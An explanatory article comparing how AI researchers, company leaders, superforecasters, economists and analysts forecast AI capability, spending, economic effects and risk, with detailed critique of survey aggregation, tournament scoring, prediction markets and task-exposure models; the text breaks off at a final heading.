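# Comparing forecasts of AI progress and risk by expert group and method

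## Who forecasts AI and what they forecast

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do, how much companies will spend on them and earn from them, how they will change the economy, and what harm they may cause. Governments use these estimates to plan and investors use them to decide where to put money, yet the estimates often differ widely. For example, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, whose median (middle) forecast was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s. People in and around AI companies have given much higher figures. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at its rival OpenAI, has written of 30% or more within the decade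 (both quoted in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). An economy growing 2.5% a year takes 28 years to double, while one growing 30% a year takes less than three.

The economists gave a best guess, while Amodei and Aschenbrenner described what AI *could* do. How much of the gap between their forecasts is real disagreement depends on the speaker, the audience, and the topic.

### The five groups

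AI researchers do or publish technical work on AI, in universities or companies. Surveys usually reach them through their papers. AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016, questions authors at leading AI conferences and journals, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of its 2024 round. The readers are mostly other researchers and policymakers. Researchers know which technical problems are giving way and which are stuck, and those employed at a leading company also see models before release. But a researcher's career depends on results and publications, and hardly at all on whether a date given in a survey turns out right. People who expect much of AI may also be likelier to work on it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list that selection effect among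 the weaknesses of expert surveys. (Language models drafted most of their review, for the research organisation RAND, and the four researchers checked and revised it.)

Company leaders are the heads and founders of the firms that build the most capable models. They often address investors, customers, potential recruits and governments in the same interview or essay. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than a large panel of experts did. They may well have information the panel lacks, since they see unreleased models, next year's budgets and internal figures on how much AI already speeds up their own research.

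AI firms also benefit when people believe their forecasts, because predicting very capable AI soon helps them raise capital and hire. Their enormous investments are some evidence that they believe these forecasts themselves. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, the firms that invest the most are often the ones predicting the earliest dates, so the spending is weak independent confirmation, and a firm may invest only to keep up with a competitor. Warnings are harder to interpret. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, which would be an odd claim to make only to sell a product, but it could also persuade investors that the product is powerful.

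Superforecasters are generalists whose reputation depends on a measured record of accuracy. Most of those surveyed by Karger and colleagues had finished in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and the rest had done very well on a public forecasting site. They forecast for research institutes and paying clients. They use mostly public information, so they depend on what researchers and companies choose to publish.

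Scoring also gives forecasters less incentive to be accurate about distant dates, because nobody can reward them this year for being right about 2050. Karger and colleagues therefore paid superforecasters $60 an hour and economists $100, and offered prizes for the most insightful explanations. This arrangement is sensible, but it rewards good argument, which is a different skill from accuracy. It is an open question whether a forecasting record or knowledge of the subject matters more for distant dates; Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one against the other.

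Economists who forecast AI work in universities, central banks and bodies such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They write for one another and for governments setting budgets. Academic economists earn credit for models their colleagues accept, while those in official institutions earn it for baseline forecasts that cause no embarrassment. Both groups have decades of statistics on output, wages and the slow spread of earlier technologies, but few of them see what AI companies have not yet released.

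Incentives do not explain every forecasting error. *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* examined forecasters affiliated with the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, who have strong reasons to be unbiased and no client to please. Their growth forecasts still started high and fell as the date being forecast came nearer, a pattern called a "walk-down".

Business and technology analysts at banks, consultancies and market research firms forecast AI spending, revenue, adoption and productivity for paying clients. They read company accounts, talk to managers and suppliers, and survey customers. Analysts at banks and brokers have reason to stay on good terms with the managers of the companies they cover. *Talking Down the Competition* finds that analysts also issue gloomier forecasts for competitors of their bank's clients than for unrelated firms, and more so when the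 client is important to the bank. The research covers company forecasts in general, but a bank that arranges finance for an AI company is in the same position.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum's model of professional economic forecasters is relevant to all five groups. In the model, forecasters earn money partly by being accurate and partly by attracting publicity. Their forecasts differ even when they have identical information, because a correct forecast that many others share wins little attention. Those whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus. Twenty years of US growth forecasts fitted the model. The consensus was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster, yet many kept departing from it. Forecasts that make headlines are therefore likely to be unusual. Green's *Analyst Incentives* makes the more general point that the single number a forecaster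 reports under uncertainty depends on how the forecaster is paid, and need not be the average of the outcomes he or she thinks possible.

The groups overlap. An economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs who forecasts productivity for clients has an analyst's incentives, and an AI researcher with shares in OpenAI has some of the incentives of a company leader. A forecaster's employer and audience are usually a better guide to their incentives than their job title.

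### The four things they forecast

Capability forecasts are about what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Some forecast a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Others forecast a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Others forecast when AI will reach a broad threshold, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

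Financial forecasts of AI cover spending and revenue. Much of the spending is capital spending, which pays for lasting assets such as data centres and chips. These forecasts look only a short way ahead, so they can soon be checked against company accounts. Quartz's *Is the AI boom actually a bubble?* reports a typical one, in which the bank Citi expected the largest data-centre operators to spend $490 billion in the following year. Analysts' forecasts can follow companies' own plans so closely that they hardly count as separate opinions. *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, from Coatue, an investment firm with its own interest in the boom, describes analysts who raised their figures after each company update, until the consensus for 2026 reached about $518 billion, 65% above its level at the start of the year.

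Some forecasts concern economic effects, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), employment, wages, or total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Any such forecast depends on implicit forecasts of AI capability and adoption. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because a system can exist for years before firms reorganise around it.

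Harm is the most varied of the four categories. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of human control over AI) and systemic risks (including damage to the labour market). A forecast of mass unemployment therefore belongs under both economic effects and harm. Forecasters can count past cases of some harms, but others, above all human extinction, have no precedent, so forecasters can only state a probability and argue for it.

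The table shows the usual pattern, from which individuals often depart.

| Group | Usually forecasts | Usual horizon | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Capability, harm | A few years to a century | Survey answers; extending trends in test results |
| Company leaders | Capability; sometimes jobs and growth | One to five years | Personal judgement, informed by internal models and plans |
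| Superforecasters | Any question with a checkable answer, including harm | Months to 2050, sometimes 2100 | Past frequencies, adjusted for the case; pooled answers |
| Economists | Economic effects | Five to ten years; sometimes 2050 or later | Growth models; estimates of which tasks AI can do |
| Business and technology analysts | Spending, revenue, adoption, productivity | One quarter to ten years | Company plans and accounts; customer surveys; market models |

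### A few tools

A median forecast can be the middle answer in a group or the date by which one person gives an event a 50% chance. Survey reports tend to combine the two. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2030 as the experts' median for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, meaning that the middle expert gives a 50% chance of such AI by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

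A median date doesn't show the spread around it, so careful forecasters give a probability distribution over possible dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the chance of early arrival, which safety planners most need to know.

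A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a condition they gave a 14% chance. If a scenario with a 14% chance adds one percentage point to growth, it raises the average over all scenarios by only 0.14 points, so the same person can forecast fast growth in that scenario and still forecast ordinary growth overall.

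A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. It is the natural place to start a forecast, and disagreements are nearly always about which cases are comparable. For example, US factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months. Both are precedents for the spread of AI, but they suggest very different speeds.

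Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Checking calibration requires many settled questions, and there are none about the arrival of AGI.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 2025 the expert panel that Wladawsky-Berger describes estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter of the experts said 81%, the least optimistic 30%. For a case in which the event happens, the outcome is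 1 and the two forecasts score:

Forecast of 81%: (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036

Forecast of 30%: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The result of one question is weak evidence, because events with a 30% chance happen often, but a gap of that size over fifty questions would be hard to explain by luck.

### The order of work

Even careful writers slip when they set forecasts side by side. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares the economist Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with his colleague Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach GDP growth of 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.71% is a ten-year total and 18% a yearly rate. Put both on a yearly basis and the ratio is about 250. Even then, one number is AI's contribution to productivity and the other is the growth of the whole economy in an extreme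 scenario. A comparison goes better in this order:

1. Find out how the forecaster arrived at the number, when, and in answer to what exact question.
2. Put it on the same scale as the others.
3. Check the forecaster's record.
4. Find the cause of any disagreement that is left.
5. Decide how much weight each forecast deserves.

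## How surveys, tournaments and panels collect forecasts

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the survey.

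By then, the answers from the survey's 1,580 respondents were 21 months old. Outdated answers are the easiest problem to spot in a survey, because organisers nearly always state when they collected them. It is harder to find out who replied, what the organisers asked and how they combined the replies, and any of these can change a forecast date by years or decades.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 replied. In 2023 it widened the pool to six conferences and journals and wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone whose contact details it could find. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. They were offered payment, typically $50, for about 15 minutes' work. The 2023 round is the best for studying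 the method because someone outside AI Impacts has reanalyzed its raw data.

To ask more questions while keeping the survey short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when machines would do every task (HLMI), and 774 estimated when machines could take over every occupation. Each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, received around 250 estimates. Random assignment keeps these subgroups representative of everyone who replied, but a headline about "2,778 researchers" may be based on answers from little more than a quarter of them.

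All the dates are for feasibility, not adoption. For the narrower tasks, AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, should it choose to.

AI Impacts repeats its questions so that it can track changes in opinion, though it mostly hears from different people each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, reports that the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2060 in the 2022 round, and then 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 round. The extra conferences surveyed in 2023 don't explain the jump, since adding them had no notable effect on opinion. But the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

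Researchers had therefore changed their answers to the broad question far more than their answers to concrete questions about its parts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two rounds, and some of the 13-year shift may reflect a change of mood more than new technical judgement. A sharp move in a headline date is worth checking against the answers to concrete questions in the same survey.

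### From three answers to one curve

Survey reports usually show a smooth curve of probability against time, but AI Impacts asked each respondent for only three points, each pairing a year with a probability. A typical set of answers for HLMI was a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Turning thousands of such answers into a single date takes three steps.

First, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer picks the gamma curve F that makes this sum as small as possible:

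[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

Next, it averages the curves. For each year it takes the probability on every respondent's curve and calculates the mean:

Combined probability at time t = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Finally, it reads off the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. For HLMI that year was 2047.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers, trying other methods for each step. The curve fitting seemed to be the weakest step. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly but usually misses the third, and some misses were very large. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. This happens because the sum above treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%.

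Yet when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three answers, the combined result hardly changed, because moving one person from 90% to 99.98% shifts that person's curve by about ten points, which has little effect on an average over hundreds of people.

The choice between mean and median matters much more. Suppose five people give HLMI by 2050 a chance of 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 95%. The mean is 42%, but the median is 20%. In the surveys, most people give low probabilities for earlier years, and a few high answers raise the mean. For later years, most people are nearly certain, and a minority of doubters lowers it. The mean therefore gives earlier dates than the median for low probabilities and later dates for high ones.

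| What the curve describes | Fitted curve | Averaging | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled | Through all three answers | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, and the last is his own preferred version. His rerun gives 2110 for the automation of all occupations, while the published figure is 2116. Small differences in code and data cleaning are normal in this work. AI Impacts itself first reported the HLMI date from its 2022 survey as 2059 and later as 2060. Such differences alone can produce a gap of a few years between two survey dates.

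The method produces the absurd-looking year 2843. For 2080 and 2100, most individual curves put the probability that every occupation is automated near either 0% or 100%. The mean cannot reach 80% while a large minority stays near 0%, however sure everyone else is. The 50% date has the same weakness, because it marks the year when the two groups balance, even if few respondents expect full automation around then.

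Averaging the years directly would be worse. Among people AI Impacts asked how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 784,000.

Statisticians often recommend another method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give 10% and 1%, so their ordinary mean is 5.5% and their geometric mean of odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to the equivalent of 1.0%. The method fails on the survey data because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one pulls the whole result toward that extreme. It is still worth checking which method was used when a group forecasts a rare event,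 since an ordinary mean nearly ignores the difference between forecasts of 1% and 0.1%.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. He is much more confident that a summary should show how much respondents disagree. On his pooled curve, the middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. Given that range, the difference between 2047 and 2060 matters little.

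### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts words every timing question in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent one wording. It asks half of them how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, and the other half how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50, for some questions). Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same probability curve under either wording. The table gives the median raw answers from 2023.

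| Question | When respondents supplied the years | When respondents supplied the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 50% chance within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 50% chance within 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

In the combined curves, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away (roughly 2040) for respondents who supplied years and 34 years away (roughly 2057) for those who supplied probabilities. Sandkühler and colleagues don't know which wording produces better forecasts, so they weighted both halves equally, which gives the widely cited date of 2047.

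Part of the gap may come from the assumptions in each wording. Naming the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening means accepting that it will almost certainly happen one day, whereas respondents asked for probabilities can answer zero. Many did so, and the median probability that every occupation would be automated within ten years was 0%.

In 2022 the combined 50% date for HLMI was 37 years away. In 2023 even the question wording that produced the later date put it 34 years away, so wording did not cause the change in opinion between those rounds.

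The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger. In 2023 researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Under both definitions, unaided machines had to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and respondents had to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should become able to do every task and every occupation at about the same time. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

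Sandkühler and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question on tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. The jobs they named most often were in the "computer and mathematical" category, where most of them work. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or counted the time employers take to adopt a machine, despite being told not to.

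The survey has two headline results, a date of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and writers can quote whichever suits their case. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. A reader who sees "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" may therefore not know that the same survey also produced the later date.

### Who answers, and whether the questions lead them

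About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not take part. If people who expect fast progress, or fear it, are more likely to answer, the results will be skewed towards their views. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has responded to this concern in the FAQ. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't know in advance that it covered human extinction. Payments and reminders brought in some people who would not otherwise have answered. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few sceptics could have quit partway through in annoyance. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, with similar recruitment, had a response rate of 4%.

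Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% described the subject as a particular interest. Those who said "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar loss of control, the same as the full sample. People who work on AI safety may well be over-represented in the survey, but they cannot have produced that group's median. This is a strong answer on risk, but it doesn't settle whether the dates are biased early, because someone can expect HLMI soon without having thought much about its social effects.

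The largest known bias in the sample may have made the forecast date for HLMI somewhat later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

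AI Impacts can compare respondents and non-respondents by country, sex or career stage, but not by opinion. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their views on the survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up roughly 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), has made a different criticism, that the questions are loaded. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and it uses four wordings to ask about the most serious risks. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. Half of the respondents also saw questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before any mention of extinction.

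These replies show that no single phrase is responsible for the result. They are less convincing against the broader complaint, because all four wordings mention extinction or something like it, and one gives it as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Someone who had never taken the idea seriously may write 5% out of politeness, and we can't tell how often that happens by comparing the four wordings. Forecast dates for narrow tasks, such as a robot folding laundry, are less exposed to this problem because few people have strong feelings about them.

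The AAAI ran a survey for the report of its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research, and asked for opinions instead of dates. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result does not necessarily conflict with the AI Impacts dates, though commentators have treated it as if it did. A researcher can think that current methods will fall short, expect someone to find better ones, and still give HLMI an even chance by 2047.

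Opinion surveys of this kind avoid the false precision of a single year, and people find them easy to answer. But nobody can score the replies later, because the terms are too vague. "Unlikely" may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another, and respondents may disagree about what still counts as a "current approach" after several years of new techniques. Readers also often mistake the percentage of respondents who gave an answer for a probability. If 76% of respondents call something unlikely, that doesn't mean there is a 76% chance it won't happen.

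### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys collect quick, private answers from people who have no particular reason to get them right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix both problems with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June through October, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts forecast the chances of catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes, and answered related questions about AI progress.

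The participants worked in four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams from their own group, then in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, and finally considered another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout and had to write down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about AI at the end.

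The institute used reciprocal scoring to reward accuracy on questions beyond 2030, as Rose Hadshar explains in an account she wrote with the institute. Each participant gave a personal forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say. The best scores went to those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately.

The idea is that a group of careful people who have pooled their arguments will come close to the truth, so predicting the group's answer is much the same task as finding the right one. There is some evidence that people who predict the group's answer well also forecast well over short periods, but nobody knows whether the link holds over 80 years.

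A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards knowledge of other people. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their high scores may reflect only that familiarity. Participants were not directly rewarded for their own forecasts for 2100, so anyone with an unusual but well-founded view could gain only the rationale prizes by arguing for it.

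Giving extra weight to people with high reciprocal scores lowers the estimated risk, because in both groups they gave lower probabilities of disaster. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. Among the top-scoring fifth of those experts it was 0.24%, but that fifth was only five people.

Small samples are a problem throughout. The 80 domain experts included specialists in several kinds of risk, and only about 30 of them counted as experts on AI. A median of 30 answers can move a good deal if a few people leave. After the tournament, the institute sent out a follow-up survey, which 78 of the 88 superforecasters who had forecast AI extinction risk answered. The median tournament forecast of those 78 was 0.225%, against 0.38% for all 88, so leaving out ten people lowered the median by about two-fifths even though no one had changed their forecast. Two tables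 from the tournament can therefore differ simply because they cover different people.

The follow-up also used looser definitions. In the tournament, extinction meant that AI caused the human population to fall below 5,000, while the follow-up asked about "human extinction" without defining it. The institute stopped taking tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Writers still quote the tournament as the considered opinion of superforecasters on AI, and it is the most carefully argued collection of its kind, but participants made all their forecasts before most of them could have used a capable chatbot.

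### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys its participants every month to keep the forecasts current. It started in 2025 and will run for three years. The 339 experts at launch were academic computer scientists, AI company employees, economists, and researchers at policy institutes and think tanks. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so the groups' forecasts can be compared directly.

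If the median date in a new AI Impacts survey is earlier than in the last one, either researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have replied. A panel returns to the same people, so the organisers can see who changed their forecasts and ask why. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of participants' written reasons. Many of the panel's questions concern the next year or two, so readers can check a growing record of its forecasts against outcomes. They cannot yet do this with the tournament's forecasts for 2100 or the survey's dates for HLMI.

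The panel's experts still come from a list that the institute drew up. The expert median combines answers from computer scientists who build AI models and economists who study labour markets. If those groups hold different views, the median depends on how many of each the institute recruited. It may be worth looking separately at the computer scientists' answers to questions about software and the economists' answers to questions about wages.

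Monthly questions also take up busy people's time. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his own forecasts there formal but rushed. He says AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his early forecasts that year halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That is a reasonable way to handle doubt, but if many panellists do it, the panel's median will fall between the two trends instead of matching the one that actually occurs.

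Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own doubt and how much from disagreement between experts. The standard way to separate the two is this:

Total variation = average variation within each person's forecast + variation between people's central forecasts

Disagreement between experts about the central forecast made up roughly half of the variation, and the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts made up the other half. A published median leaves out both. Reports often print the range of the middle half of the panel's forecasts beside the median, but this range covers only the disagreement, and readers easily mistake it for the experts' full uncertainty.

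The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Nobody can measure objectively which scenario will fit best, so the institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of panellists would choose each one in 2030. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP* and the accompanying report at first misreported this figure as the probability of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute restored the original wording.

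The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives to "rapid" being the majority verdict. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate". This expert would answer 23% but see no chance of "rapid" being the majority verdict. Another might think that the evidence by 2030 will be so clear that everyone will agree, and give a 23% chance that they will all agree on "rapid". This expert would also answer 23%. Readers can't tell from the published average which kind of expert was more common.

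### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, lets anyone join, whereas organisers choose the participants in surveys and panels. Users give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a whole distribution for a date or quantity, and can change their forecast until the question closes. The site displays a community forecast, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It can therefore shift within days of a new model's release, while a survey's results reflect participants' views when it was conducted.

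Most users earn points and a public ranking, though some of the site's tournaments pay cash prizes. The points depend on the logarithm of the probability that the user gave to what actually happened. A rule of this kind encourages honesty. Suppose a user thinks that an event has a 70% chance and considers reporting some other number, q. The expected score is

0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

and it is highest when q is exactly 0.7. Shading the forecast in either direction loses points on average. The Brier score has the same property.

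Metaculus also gives users only a weak incentive to forecast distant dates, so they have more reason to spend their time on questions that close this year. A long-range question may have attracted hundreds of forecasts, many from people who never came back to update them. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps, but it also lets a small group of active users move the median, so it is worth checking how many people have forecast lately before quoting a Metaculus date. The crowd is also more self-selected than any mailing list of conference authors, since people come to the site because they like forecasting, and those who choose the AI questions tend to follow AI closely.

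Forecasts also depend on how a question defines its terms. A question about AGI needs criteria for settling it, so its writer has to turn the idea into a list of tests, and users forecast when AI will pass them. The result can differ by years from a forecast of AGI in the ordinary sense, even though the question's title uses the word.

In a prediction market, people bet real money, or play money on some sites, on whether an event will happen. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it trades at 30 cents, traders consider the event roughly 30% likely, and anyone confident that the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. Trading combines these judgments into a single price, so nobody has to choose between a mean and a median. People with more money or stronger convictions have more influence on the price. This improves the forecast when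 the traders with the most money are also the best informed, but worsens it when they are merely enthusiastic.

Prices of long-dated contracts can be poor estimates of probability because traders' money is tied up until the contracts pay out. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI exists by then, and a trader at the end of 2026 thinks the chance is 50%. If safe investments earn 4% a year, a dollar in 14 years is worth 1/1.04¹⁴, or about 58 cents, today. The trader will therefore pay at most 29 cents for either side of the contract, and "no" costs that little only when "yes" trades above 71 cents. Between 29 and 71 cents, even a trader who firmly believes the chance is 50% has no reason to correct the price. With one year to go, that range is only 48 to 52 cents. Some markets pay interest on stakes, which narrows the range, but fees and thin trading widen it. A market price for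 next year's benchmark scores is therefore much more reliable as a probability than a price for AGI in 2040.

Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, while the estimate for HLMI from the latest large survey of researchers was still 2047. These forecasts differ in timing and definition as well as in who made them. The researchers had answered in October 2023, whereas the traders were responding to two more years of progress, and HLMI is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

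Prediction markets are close to useless for forecasting human extinction. Nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will go extinct, so only the "no" side is worth owning, and the price will stay near zero whatever traders believe.

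## How business analysts and economists arrive at their numbers

Business analysts and economists more often start from things they can count, such as tasks, sales or orders, and add assumptions about how these will change. Unlike the opinions collected by surveys, panels and markets, the resulting forecasts can be recalculated by any reader who knows the inputs. But the result usually depends mainly on one or two inputs, and the evidence for those is often limited.

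### Task exposure

Most forecasts of AI's effect on work split jobs into tasks. The forecaster takes a list of what people do in each occupation, judges which tasks AI can do, adds up those tasks by hours or wages, and assumes a speed at which employers will adopt the technology.

The consultancy McKinsey used this method in its 2017 report *A Future That Works*. It split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and judged that existing technology could automate roughly half of those activities. It then allowed time for developers to build products, for prices to fall below wages, and for employers to buy the products. In its middle scenario, machines would do half of all current work activities by 2055, give or take 20 years.

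McKinsey repeated the exercise in 2023, in *The economic potential of generative AI*, and moved the middle date to 2045, with a range from 2030 to 2060. It had changed its view of what AI could do, moving the first year in which machines might understand language as well as a typical person from 2027 to 2023.

Two economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, published the other much-quoted estimate in 2023. They found that about two-thirds of US jobs were exposed to AI, and that AI could take over 25–50% of the work in most of those:

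Low end: 2/3 × 25% = 17% of all work

High end: 2/3 × 50% = 33% of all work

Their own figure was about a quarter. From this they estimated that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. The ten years begin only after adoption has become widespread, and the forecast has no start date, so slow growth in 2024 or 2025 could not have refuted it.

Adoption is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Forecasters usually assume an S-shaped curve, on which a few firms start, most follow and the last hold out. A common version is

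Share adopted after t years = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which half of the eventual users have adopted and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose k is 0.4 and AI could do a quarter of all work. If m is year 8, adoption reaches 69% by year 10 and AI does 17% of all work. If m is year 12, adoption reaches only 31% and AI does 8%. A four-year change in a date that nobody can observe in advance halves the forecast.

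Published ranges show the same sensitivity. McKinsey's 2023 report estimated that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040, depending on how fast it was adopted and how workers used the time they saved. SUERF's policy brief *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* gives a range for countries such as the United States and Britain of 0.4 points a year with slow adoption to 1.3 with fast adoption. The range for Italy and Japan is lower, at 0.2 to 0.8, partly because finance, computing and similar services make up less of their economies.

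### Acemoglu's calculation, one input at a time

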